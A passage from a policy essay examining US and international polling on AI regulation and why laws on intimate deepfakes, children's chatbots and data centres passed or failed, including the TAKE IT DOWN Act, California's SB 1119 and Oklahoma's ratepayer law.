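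People with the most social influence gave safety less priority. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 respondents who had a high income, a high level of education and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 who had none of these. The safety effect was 8.5 points smaller in the first group. The comparison was exploratory and the respondents were not politicians, but it suggests one way policymakers could end up giving safety less weight than the average citizen does.

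### What the experiment did not vary

The experiment directly addresses only one of the five dimensions that separate a deepfake law from a frontier standard, which is whether a policy depends on other governments. Even that match is loose, because an "international" proposal meant one whose rules many countries would agree on, and respondents were not told who would gain from it. Those who chose it may have wanted to protect foreigners, or may have thought that shared rules would better protect people at home.

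The experiment did not vary timing. "People's safety against AI harms" could mean protection from a biased police camera next month or from a catastrophe in 2045. The three introductions make the first reading more likely, since they mention lost jobs, over-policing and drones. The large preference for safety is therefore not evidence that people support long-term measures.

The proposals also did not specify a cost. Ehret's earlier *Public preferences for governing AI technology* examined how economic consequences affect support for AI rules, and Lundgren and Tallberg cite it as evidence that perceived consequences shape attitudes to regulation. A test of the whole claim would give each proposal a cost, a date and a group of beneficiaries, much as experiments on climate treaties have included a cost to households.

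Respondents who expected AI to affect them badly in a particular area, such as their workplace, preferred safety more strongly there. This fits the idea that people support protection from harms that would affect them directly. But those expectations were not randomly assigned, and people who worry about AI in general may both expect worse effects and prefer safety more strongly.

### Which international agreements people prefer

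In *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv ran a larger conjoint experiment in which every proposal was international. They surveyed 45,135 adults in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States between June and August 2024. The proposals varied in how many countries would take part (40 to 160), who would lead the drafting, how countries would enforce the agreement and which AI problem it would address.

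Respondents favoured broad participation most strongly, preferred the United Nations as leader and supported some form of enforcement. Broad participation and enforcement make sense for people who worry about free riding, because other countries could easily ignore an unenforced agreement among 40 countries. Gallego and colleagues had suggested in advance that the public might care about such collective action problems, although respondents may also just have liked the sound of a large agreement.

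A less expected result is that the subjects people worried about most were not the ones they most wanted an agreement to cover. When Gallego and colleagues asked people to rank their worries, autonomous weapons and job losses came out on top, but in the conjoint, agreements on protecting user data did best. This could be a sign that people favour measures with a near benefit, since privacy affects almost everybody with a phone, while weapons are remote for most respondents. Gallego and colleagues suggest instead that people may think governance works better on privacy. They call the reason for the discrepancy unclear, and the experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

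A more conventional poll supports the finding that Americans are split on international rules. In May, Fox News (2026) interviewed 1,002 registered voters drawn at random from a national voter file. They put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation by 80% to 19%. But only 51% wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while 49% preferred it to act independently. About six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and a similar share of Republicans favoured acting alone.

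Many Americans seem undecided about who should run advanced AI, rather than opposed to foreign involvement. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults that RAND, a research organisation, conducted in March and April 2025. When asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems, respondents chose "none of the above" more than any other answer. Among those who did pick an institution, more than half chose either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and companies. People who thought it more important to monitor advanced AI were more likely to choose the multinational option. Since 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten, quite a few people must want the United States to lead in AI and also share control of it.

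### The AI Policy Institute's poll and its wording

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) conducts some of the most detailed polling on frontier regulation. It describes its research as independent, but it also uses its polls to argue for regulation. In a release titled *New Polling*, for example, it announced that an "overwhelming majority" of voters in close races wanted AI safety rules. This advocacy is a reason to read the poll questions before the headlines, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

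For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), AIPI surveyed 1,007 likely voters through online opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. In the best-known result, 78% preferred mandatory safety standards for advanced AI and 8% preferred no regulation. The report says its central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached", but the full wording in *AI Toplines* (2026) contains no argument against the standards. The question described the standards as guardrails against bioweapons and AI that evades human control. The only alternative was to leave all responsibility for illegal activity with users, so its 8% support is not surprising.

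Other questions in the same poll did include arguments on both sides. The table compares the two groups.

| Measure | Argument against it in the question | Support | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch | No | 86% | 6% |
| Action by Congress on loss of control | No | 84% | 7% |
| Mandatory standards, against no regulation | No | 78% | 8% |
| Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | Yes | 69% | 14% |
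| Formal safety review before release | Yes | 65% | 19% |
| Government testing for national security risks | Yes | 59% | 23% |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | Yes | 55% | 26% |

Support was lower whenever respondents read an argument against the measure, typically by 10 to 25 points. Some of this difference reflects the measures themselves, but a headline figure above 80% probably indicates people's general sympathies better than it predicts their views after an industry campaign. Even so, the least popular domestic measure in the table had more than twice as many supporters as opponents. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults by a different pollster, found that 89% would make AI companies disclose safety test results and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system.

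Shared international standards came last in the table, 4 points behind government testing and 10 behind formal review. The gap with government testing comes entirely from Republicans, 65% of whom supported testing while only 49% supported international standards. Democrats supported the two almost equally, at 56% and 55%, and independents slightly preferred international standards. The argument against international standards also included warnings about foreign influence over American companies and unrestricted Chinese development, which may have put off Republicans in particular.

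AIPI's 55% and Fox News's 51% are similar but come from different questions, and an American politician could honestly cite either result. AIPI asked whether people supported cooperation, and 19% were unsure. Fox News asked people to choose between cooperation and independent action, and almost everyone chose one. More Republicans supported than opposed shared standards in the AIPI poll, but most preferred to act alone in the Fox News poll.

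The AIPI poll also allows a rough comparison between a local measure and a global one. Given a choice between banning a local data centre and allowing it with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose the data centre. Given a choice between a temporary ban on more powerful AI systems and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. The temporary ban, whose benefit is more diffuse and distant, did slightly better, but the two are nearly level given the margin of error.

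The local ban becomes the more popular of the two when respondents are offered a compromise. When AIPI made the alternative a data centre with guardrails instead of an unregulated one, support for the local ban fell to 38%. When it made the alternative mandatory standards instead of no AI regulation, support for the ban on powerful systems fell to 21%. This suggests that opinion on local measures may be firmer, although the compromises differed in that the one for data centres also covered matters such as retraining for workers.

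### Present harms and existential risk

Voters could also neglect distant risks because nearer ones occupy their attention. The opposite worry is more common in debates about AI, where critics argue that talk of human extinction distracts the public from harms such as biased algorithms and deepfake pornography. Both worries assume that concern about one kind of risk reduces concern about the other.

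Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) tested the critics' claim in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI, and a control group read none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

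The headlines about existential risk made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. The third and largest experiment found no such effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human traits to AI, adds that the finding concerns individuals. One risk could still crowd out the other among legislatures and funders, which have limited time and money.

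Participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones, though they expected a similar impact if either occurred. They seem to discount a catastrophe because they doubt it will happen rather than because they would mind it less. But the experiment cannot distinguish people who doubt a catastrophe will ever happen from people who expect one later, because someone who expects it in twenty years would also have rated it unlikely within ten.

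Before these experiments, many people already agreed that the distant risk deserved attention. In a YouGov poll for AIPI in July 2023, 70% of US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement the following year.

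More recent polls show that many Americans also worry about nearer harms. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. In May, CBS News (2026) reported that most Americans, younger and older, thought AI would reduce the number of jobs. Neither poll measured whether people would choose a policy on jobs over one on catastrophic risk, but both show that a politician who talks about AI's everyday effects has a large audience.

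### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Officials' opinions can change quickly. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, which closed half of the gap with Democrats. Events other than ChatGPT's release may have contributed to the overall rise, but its size suggests that support for regulation is not a fixed trait of either party.

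The officials' views on particular policies do not fit the claim. Stricter data privacy rules, which benefit each person fairly immediately, had the most support, at 80%. But 72% backed a broad requirement that AI systems be safe, robust and fair, while only 52% backed auditing hiring systems for bias, which has much more identifiable beneficiaries. The broad requirement's breadth and vagueness may have increased its support, since it is hard to oppose safe and fair systems.

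International questions produced the most uncertainty. About a quarter of officials answered "don't know" when Hatz and colleagues asked how AI would affect international conflict or the chance of a war between great powers, although about a fifth gave the same answer on inequality. The officials also doubted their own role in AI policy. 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% did not feel well enough informed to make them. By 2026, data centres were taking up much of their planning meetings, which few of them would have expected.

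### A support gap or a salience gap?

On this evidence, the United States and China have a moderate support gap for international rules, but the gap disappears or reverses in the other five countries that Lundgren and Tallberg studied. There is little sign of a gap for domestic frontier safety rules, which American voters back by wide margins even after reading arguments against them. This pattern is roughly what Olson's argument predicts. These surveys did not test whether people would support a measure less if they knew that its benefits were twenty years away. Respondents who favoured tests for cyberattacks or bioweapons may well have thought of those dangers as near, particularly after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because it could find and exploit flaws in widely used software.

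Support is different from salience, which is how much weight people give an issue when they vote or act. In an invented example, a legislator's district has 100,000 voters, and 75,000 of them support each of two bills. The first bill protects children from chatbots, and 4,000 of its supporters would change their vote over it. The second covers testing of frontier models, and only 200 would change their vote over it. If an industry campaign against either bill would lose her 1,000 votes, she gains votes overall by backing the first but loses votes by backing the second. A poll that measured only support would show no difference between the bills.

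The usual poll questions do not measure well how much AI matters to voters relative to other issues. Fox News found that 77% of voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, but a voter can call AI urgent and still care far more about the price of food. AIPI found that 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, which is a prediction about politics, not the respondent's own priorities. It would be better to have people rank AI against other issues, and better still to use exit polls, in which people who have just voted say what mattered to them.

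Indirect evidence suggests that salience was low, at least until recently. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, an Oxford research centre's review of earlier surveys, described job loss as one of the most prominent risks in people's minds but not yet an overwhelming concern. A risk that most people consider less likely was presumably even less of a concern. The most common answer in the RAND survey was "none of the above", which also seems more likely to come from people who want oversight in principle than from people who have a particular bill in mind.

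Near and distant measures can differ in salience even when they have similar support. AIPI found that nearly twice as many people would still ban a local data centre when offered a regulated one as would still ban more powerful AI. The people who would still ban the data centre are the most likely to attend a planning meeting. The comparison measures how firmly people hold their opinions, which is not quite the same as how they vote, but it is a better clue to how a legislator will behave than the 86% support for an off switch.

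## Laws on intimate deepfakes and on chatbots used by children

Polls show little difference in support between domestic measures with near benefits and those with distant ones, so if laws on sexual deepfakes and children's chatbots pass more easily, the reason is probably something other than public approval. Both subjects have victims whose names legislators know. Many of the laws also require fairly little of companies, so it is hard to tell whether the known victims or the light requirements made them easier to pass.

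### The TAKE IT DOWN Act, from complaint to sentence

The federal law began with a family that could not get explicit images removed. Elliston Berry was 14 when a classmate used an app to make the images of her and sent them to other pupils. Her mother tried for months to have Snapchat take them down and then contacted Senator Cruz's office, according to CBS News' *House passes "Take it Down Act"*. Cruz said afterwards that getting such images removed should not take a phone call from a senator, and the law's 48-hour removal duty directly addresses that complaint. He also credited three other campaigners, Francesca Mani, Breeze Liu and Brandon Guffey.

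Hardly anyone in Congress voted against the Take It Down Act. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz-Klobuchar Bill to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’* records that the committee and the full Senate both passed the first version unanimously, but the House let it lapse at the end of 2024. The Senate passed the new version unanimously on 13 February 2025, according to Privacy Daily's *House Passes Take It Down Act on Near-Unanimous Vote Despite Privacy Concerns* (2025). A House committee approved it almost unanimously in early April, The 19th reported, and only two members, both Republicans, voted against it in the full House.

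The companies that would have to remove the images supported the bill. More than 120 organisations endorsed it, and the Senate Commerce Committee's list includes Meta, Google, Microsoft, TikTok, X and the US Chamber of Commerce, as well as police and victims' groups. Perhaps the companies expected removal to cost them little, or perhaps none wanted to argue in public with a teenager who had been a victim of such images.

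The criminal provisions took effect as soon as the president signed the law, while platforms had a year to prepare for the removal duty. In May 2026, shortly before the deadline, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces this duty, wrote to remind 15 large companies of it. On 19 May the FTC (2026) opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignore them. It then sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) describes how the department used the criminal provisions in June to seize websites that had published fake nude images of famous women.

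The first conviction under the Take It Down Act came on 7 April 2026, almost eleven months after enactment, when an Ohio man pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, along with cyberstalking and producing obscene images of children. He had harassed at least six women, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. On 8 September he was sentenced to 15 years. The Act can't be credited with the whole sentence, because the other two offences were serious in themselves and most of his conduct took place before the Act existed. But Ohio had no law that specifically addressed deepfakes, as Cole (2026) notes in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, and the early local charges against him were misdemeanours.

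### Nearly every state has a law too

According to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States*, 46 states had laws on sexually explicit deepfakes on 9 January 2026. A year earlier, 32 did. Most of the increase came in the first half of 2025, when 13 states adopted their first such law (Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report*, 2025). Congress was debating the federal Act in the same months, but states evidently did not leave the matter to the federal government. They had no legal reason to, because the Act does not preempt state laws on these images (WashU Law's *Explicit Images*).

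The laws differ widely in what they cover. Many states only extended an existing law on intimate images to include AI-made ones, whereas Louisiana wrote new offences. Wisconsin's law protects only minors, according to 404 Media. The count of 46 states therefore overstates the protection adult victims have in some of them, though it does show that such laws face little opposition.

Biometric Update attributes the consensus to a belief that legislators can address intimate abuse without touching core political speech. The contrast with election deepfakes supports this explanation. Only 28 states had laws on election deepfakes in January 2026, although the victims are politicians, who are an organised group. A faked speech by a candidate, unlike a faked nude image of a schoolgirl, is close to satire and campaign argument, which American courts protect strongly.

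### From lawsuits to chatbot laws

Laws on companion chatbots followed lawsuits by bereaved parents. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI. He had first used ChatGPT for help with math homework, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026). The family alleges that the chatbot gave him harmful information and drew him away from the people around him.

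New York adopted the first of the 2025 laws in its state budget that spring, before the Raine case. California followed in October with SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires companies to remind users that they are talking to a chatbot. Companies must also publish a protocol for dealing with signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users who show them to a crisis service (Mondaq, 2026).

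The 14 state laws of early 2026, passed in both Republican and Democratic states, mostly copied this core. Brennen found that they require warnings that the chatbot is not human and measures against self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Some states added parental tools or limits on features that encourage emotional dependence, according to the Transparency Coalition (2026), an advocacy group that advised many of the bills' authors. Oregon requires a reminder to take a break at least every three hours. Connecticut's chatbot rules, which start in January 2027, are part of a much larger act that also protects whistleblowers at frontier AI developers, according to the National Law Review. The whistleblower protections, which have diffuse benefits, therefore became law together with chatbot rules that have concentrated benefits, although that alone doesn't prove that the protections would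 have failed on their own.

The parties disagree about how a company should know that a user is a child. Brennen reports that Republican bills more often require strong age verification and parental oversight. Verification matters because a rule for minors does little if a 13-year-old can claim to be 30. But to check ages reliably, a company has to check adults too, which means collecting identity documents or face scans from people who may be discussing private matters. Parental oversight creates a similar privacy problem for teenagers who don't want a parent to know why they are looking for help.

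Many more bills had not passed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, some still under consideration. The largest of the later laws was California's SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September along with a dozen other bills on children and technology.

Congress has been slower on chatbots. In October 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who also sponsored the frontier testing bill, introduced the GUARD Act, which would keep AI companions away from minors and require companies to verify users' ages. Jefferson Public Radio reported that Newsom was still criticising the federal government's lack of urgency at the September 2026 signing. A second federal bill on deepfakes, the DEFIANCE Act, would let victims sue the people who make and spread the images. The Senate passed it in July 2024, but it died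 in the House. The Senate passed it again on 13 January 2026, and Recording Law's *Deepfake & AI Voice Cloning Laws by State (2026)* then listed it as pending in the House.

### Why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed another

Sympathy for children was not enough to give California a much stricter chatbot law than the one it passed in 2025. AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18 unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. Newsom vetoed it hours after he signed SB 243, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*. Both bills would protect the same children, and the Raine family's lawsuit was already public.

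In his veto message, Newsom said that he shared the bill's aim and wanted teenagers to learn to use AI safely, but that restrictions this broad might unintentionally amount to a total ban on minors using such products. Because language models produce different answers to the same question, developers can make a harmful answer rare but cannot prove that it will never occur. A cautious company's lawyers would therefore have told it to exclude everyone under 18. SB 243, by contrast, asked for a protocol and some reminders, which any company can supply.

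AB 1064 had a near benefit and a high cost, so it is a fair test of which matters more, and the result was mixed. The near benefit was enough for the legislature, where a majority in both chambers voted for the bill, but the governor then vetoed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) notes that he had rejected other online safety bills as too restrictive or premature.

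Bauer-Kahan came back in 2026 as one of the authors of SB 1119. This was the bill that would require companies to assess a chatbot's risks before releasing it, and in July Brennen still listed it as pending and called it a significant extension of existing law if it passed. It did pass, under the name Adam's Law, and the duties in the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* are far heavier than those of SB 243:

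- Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot to children, a company must assess the risks to them and document how it has reduced those risks.
- By default, children may use the chatbot for one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. Only a parent can change this.
- The company must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious or discouraging breaks, among other things.
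- Independent auditors must check child safety every two years, with the first audit due by 2029 for chatbots already on the market. Companies must also send a summary of each audit to the state attorney general and publish a high-level version, but those with revenue below $500 million are exempt from this reporting duty until 2032.

Fines can reach $5,000 for each child affected by a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a negligent violation affected 100,000 children, the maximum would be $500 million. Families can also sue over some breaches if a child suffers actual harm. Most of the duties start on 1 July 2027.

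OpenAI, which the Raine family was suing, supported SB 1119. It said that the law combined strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools", according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Access seems to be the main difference between SB 1119 and AB 1064, which would have let companies serve minors only if they gave a guarantee that nobody could give. Complying with SB 1119 probably costs more than refusing to serve minors, but a company that follows the procedures can keep its young users. A large company may also have seen an advantage in duties that smaller rivals would find harder to meet.

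### Visible victims or low cost?

All of the following measures had identifiable victims, so differences in their fate must come from something else.

| Measure | Main burden | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, first attempt | Removal of images within 48 hours | Passed the Senate in 2024, died in the House |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, second attempt | The same | Law in May 2025 |
| DEFIANCE Act | Lawsuits against those who make and spread images | Passed the Senate in 2024 and 2026, but the House let the first version die |
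| SB 243 | Reminders and a crisis protocol | Law in October 2025 |
| AB 1064 | A guarantee about what chatbots will do, or no users under 18 | Veto in October 2025 |
| SB 1119 | Risk assessments, time limits, audits | Law in September 2026 |
| AB 1709 | No "addictive" feeds or autoplay for users under 16 | Law in September 2026 |

The DEFIANCE Act has not become law, even though its burden falls on offenders and hardly touches platforms. The TAKE IT DOWN Act addressed the same abuse, and both bills passed the Senate in 2024 and then died in the House. The obvious difference in 2025, when the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law, was that the First Lady had chosen it for her campaign. Two bills are too few to show that her support decided the outcome, and the DEFIANCE Act may have had opponents who disliked lawsuits more than prosecutions. Still, sympathetic victims and a light burden are not enough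 to pass a bill if the people who control the timetable have other priorities.

California also shows that a bill can become law without being easy on companies. AB 1709, which covers social media rather than AI, forces platforms to either give up features that keep teenagers watching or exclude everyone under 16. Newsom signed it even though industry groups opposed it and Meta raised concerns. But platforms may have had less to gain from resisting by then than they had a year earlier. In August, Meta had agreed to a settlement of up to $17 billion with a coalition of states that included time limits for teenagers and an option to turn off autoplay. The Los Angeles Times points out that the new law goes further than the settlement, but it added less to the burden on Meta, the largest company in the industry, than it would have without the settlement.

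SB 867, another law from the same day, bans the manufacture and sale of toys with companion chatbots for children under 16, for four years according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. The cost explanation still fits this law, because political resistance depends on the cost to those who can fight back. A ban is as costly as a rule can be for the companies that make the product, but few companies had built a business on such toys, so there was no large industry to defend them.

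The cases suggest that victims and the burden on companies matter at different stages of lawmaking. Families got a problem onto the agenda and supplied the evidence for it, and no legislator wanted to vote against them. The burden on companies then influenced which version of the law survived. Utah's frontier AI bill would have put a light burden on companies but had no families behind it, and the White House stopped it with a letter.

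### Experiments on identifiable victims

The identifiable-victim effect is the idea that one known person moves us more than many unknown ones. The economist Thomas Schelling described it in 1968, in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. He observed that people would send money for an operation to save one particular girl, but would hardly notice if a lack of taxes caused hospitals to decline and slightly more patients to die.

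Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) provided the best-known evidence in *Sympathy and Callousness*. They paid participants $5 for completing a survey and let them donate some of it to charity. In one experiment, those who read about a named seven-year-old girl in Mali gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. Those who received both gave only $1.43. If legislators reacted the same way, a bill on deepfakes would start with a large advantage over a bill on frontier models.

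Later research has found a much weaker effect, or none. *The Identifiable Victim Effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) pooled the existing experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, so identification explained about 0.25% of the variation. The effect was clearer when the victim was a single child, shown in a photograph, who was poor through no fault of her own. In a field experiment in Denmark, Lesner and Rasmussen (2014) sent fundraising letters to more than 25,000 previous donors, and letters about one identified victim did not raise significantly more than letters about a group. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2023) repeated the 2007 study with about 1,000 participants and found no sign of the effect.

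The identifiable victim effect is too fragile to be a strong explanation for a vote of 409 to 2, and a donation of a few dollars is a poor model of a vote in Congress. In the effect's favor, Elliston Berry and Adam Raine fit the conditions under which Lee and Feeley found it most clearly, because each was a single young victim who was not to blame.

Identified victims can matter politically, even if their stories don't make strangers more generous, because their families can campaign. Berry's mother found a senator, and Maria Raine spoke at the signing in California and called on other states to pass similar laws. CBS News reported that Juliana Arnold, whose 17-year-old daughter died after a man lured her out through social media, spent countless hours at the state Capitol and in courtrooms. These parents acted as policy entrepreneurs, in Wilson's sense, for children who could not organise.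 They also gave the campaign a recognisable culprit and made it embarrassing to oppose the laws in public. Families can't campaign in this way for the future victims of a catastrophe, because nobody yet knows who those victims will be.

### Objections and replies

Critics of the TAKE IT DOWN Act mostly accept its aim but fear that platforms will delete lawful images too. A platform has 48 hours to decide, and it risks FTC enforcement if it leaves up an illegal image but only an annoyed user if it removes a lawful one, so it has a strong incentive to delete. Digital rights groups told Congress that the bill had no protection against bad-faith requests. Privacy Daily also reported objections from encryption advocates.

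The sponsors replied that they had drafted the Act narrowly. It covers a fake image only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real one, and it exempts good-faith disclosures, such as those to the police. The National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) explains that, for the crime, prosecutors must also prove that the image was not a matter of public concern. This reply works well for prosecutions, where a court weighs the evidence, but less well for removals, where a company's moderators decide alone and in a hurry. Mondaq's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* points out that the Act doesn't clearly define a "valid" removal request. On one reading, a complete form is enough, even if the platform has not checked its claims.

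Legislators who restrict speech have some legal reason, as well as a political one, to write laws around injuries to identifiable people. In August 2026 a federal appeals court panel held that the First Amendment protects the possession at home of AI-generated child abuse images if no real child appears in them, Cole reports. The defendant still faced charges for producing and distributing such images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act avoids this difficulty because it covers only images of identifiable people.

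Another objection is that the laws may not work. Experts told Michigan Public, in *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026), that prosecutions are increasingly difficult, and 404 Media describes reporting the abuse or suing over it as expensive and often traumatic. Supporters can answer that this is why the removal duty exists. In 2022 Congress gave victims a right to sue over intimate images, but it was of little use to someone who could not afford a lawyer or did not know who had posted the picture. Victims can request removal without a lawyer and without knowing who posted the image. How well the duty works will depend on how many platforms comply and how fast copies reappear elsewhere, and it is too early to judge after a few months of warning letters.

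The free-speech worry about chatbot laws is what children would lose. Nearly a third of teenagers in one survey found conversations with an AI companion at least as satisfying as those with friends, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Legislators cite this as a sign of danger, but some of those teenagers may have few other people to talk to. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a similar point about social media when it urged Newsom to veto AB 1709, which it said would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". Industry groups preferred to strengthen parental controls by enforcing existing laws.

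Teenagers also get around age limits, as Australia has found since it banned social media for children under 16. Newsom replied that California regulates the features instead of whether children may use the service. SB 1119 similarly settles part of the dispute over age verification, because a company that does not want to check ages may apply the children's protections to every user. Few companies will probably do so, since adults are unlikely to welcome a two-hour daily limit.

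### Where the two laws stand on the five dimensions

| Dimension | TAKE IT DOWN Act | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains | People in the images, many of them women and girls | Children who use chatbots, and their parents |
| When | Within 48 hours of a valid request | From July 2027, mostly through harms that never happen |
| Where | Mostly at home | In California, and elsewhere if companies change their products everywhere |
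| Who pays | Offenders and platforms | Chatbot companies |
| Depends on other governments | Somewhat, for sites abroad | Little |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's benefits are almost entirely immediate and local, except when images are hosted abroad. American law can punish an American who uploads an image and can pressure a platform that does business in the United States, but it has less power over a foreign site that ignores a victim's request. The Ohio offender had posted images on a website based in the Netherlands, and Dutch authorities took that site offline in May 2026.

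SB 1119 fits the claim less neatly than its name suggests. It cannot help Adam Raine, and a child protected by a risk assessment will never know it. Its benefit is avoiding a harm, which the strict definition counts as long-horizon. Its methods resemble those of the frontier laws in California and New York, under which developers also assess risks, publish safety plans and report incidents. But with SB 1119, a legislator in Sacramento could meet the mother of a child who had already died and hear from her what the law was meant to prevent.

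## Data centre rules and the 2026 midterm elections

A data centre is a large building full of computers that train and run AI models or handle ordinary internet traffic. Data centres are a more local issue than chatbots because people can see and hear them and may pay for them through their electricity bills. Rules on data centres help most people in an area rather than a few known victims, and they can be very expensive for some of the world's richest companies. These rules are therefore a good test of whether an immediate, local benefit is enough to get a measure adopted over a powerful industry's objections.

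### Why states stopped courting data centres

For about 15 years, state laws on data centres did little except grant tax breaks, according to Brennen. In Wilson's terms this was client politics. A tax exemption for computer equipment is worth a great deal to a company about to fill a building with it, while each taxpayer loses too little to notice. States also competed for projects. A governor who refused a tax break could expect the project to go to a neighbouring state, so every state had a reason to offer one, even if they would all have kept more revenue by offering none. In 2025 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, was still saying that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

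Developers gained most directly from this policy. Utilities also stood to gain from selling more electricity, construction workers from new jobs, and host towns from higher tax revenue. In polling earlier in 2026, more people thought a data centre would be good for local tax revenue than thought it would be bad, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

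The costs became more visible when electricity bills rose. Associated Press' *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) reports that utilities requested or secured more than $34 billion in rate increases in the first three quarters of 2025, over twice as much as a year earlier. Six increases in two years brought a typical Georgia Power household's bill to $175 a month, and the company proposed to spend another $15 billion on generating capacity, mostly for data centres. In November 2025 Georgia voters removed two Republicans from the commission that regulates utilities. Repairs to old grids and protection against storms and wildfires also raised bills, but data centres are easier to blame than ageing power lines, and households can't tell from their bills how much each cause contributed.

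Residents also complained about water and noise. A woman who lives near a site in Genesee County, New York, told BTPM's *Hochul* (2026) that trees and fences would not stop infrasound, which is too low to hear, from disturbing people's sleep. A proposal for a 300-megawatt data centre in nearby Tonawanda drew hundreds of protesters to a town meeting. (One megawatt is roughly the average demand of 800 American homes.)

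Utility bills may matter less to opponents than politicians assume. In a survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026, 65% opposed data centres in their communities, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% a broad distrust of AI and its industry, and only 10% utility costs. A YouGov survey from November 2025, described in the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, also found that expected quality of life affected support more than any other factor.

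A Politico poll found that opposition to a data centre within three miles of respondents' homes rose from 28% in January 2026 to 41% in July, while support fell from 37% to 24%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers, though popularity is low* (2026). Opposition rose by 20 points among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, but by less than half as much among Trump voters. Given this gap and Trump's defence of data centres, some of the change may have come from party politics as well as from experience with them.

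### The four kinds of state law

States enacted 28 data centre laws in the first half of 2026, compared with 27 in the first half of 2025, but the content was different. Several bills to require audits of energy or water use had failed in 2025. In 2026 both Republican and Democratic states adopted restrictions, perhaps encouraged by the exemption for data centre rules in Trump's order against state AI laws. Brennen sorts the new measures into four groups: protection for ratepayers, oversight, cuts to tax breaks, and moratoria.

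Oklahoma's Data Center Customer Ratepayer Protection Act of 2026 belongs to the first group. It requires electric utilities to create separate rates for very large customers, so that those customers reimburse the utility for any costs "fairly allocated to them". These include equipment that the utility installed for a customer who then leaves or uses much less power.

As an invented example, suppose a utility spends $300 million on lines and a substation for one data centre and plans to recover the money from it in equal annual payments over 20 years. If the data centre closes after five years, it will have paid $75 million, leaving $225 million unpaid. If 500,000 households covered the debt equally, each would pay $450. Under a rule like Oklahoma's, the company that closed the data centre would owe the $225 million instead.

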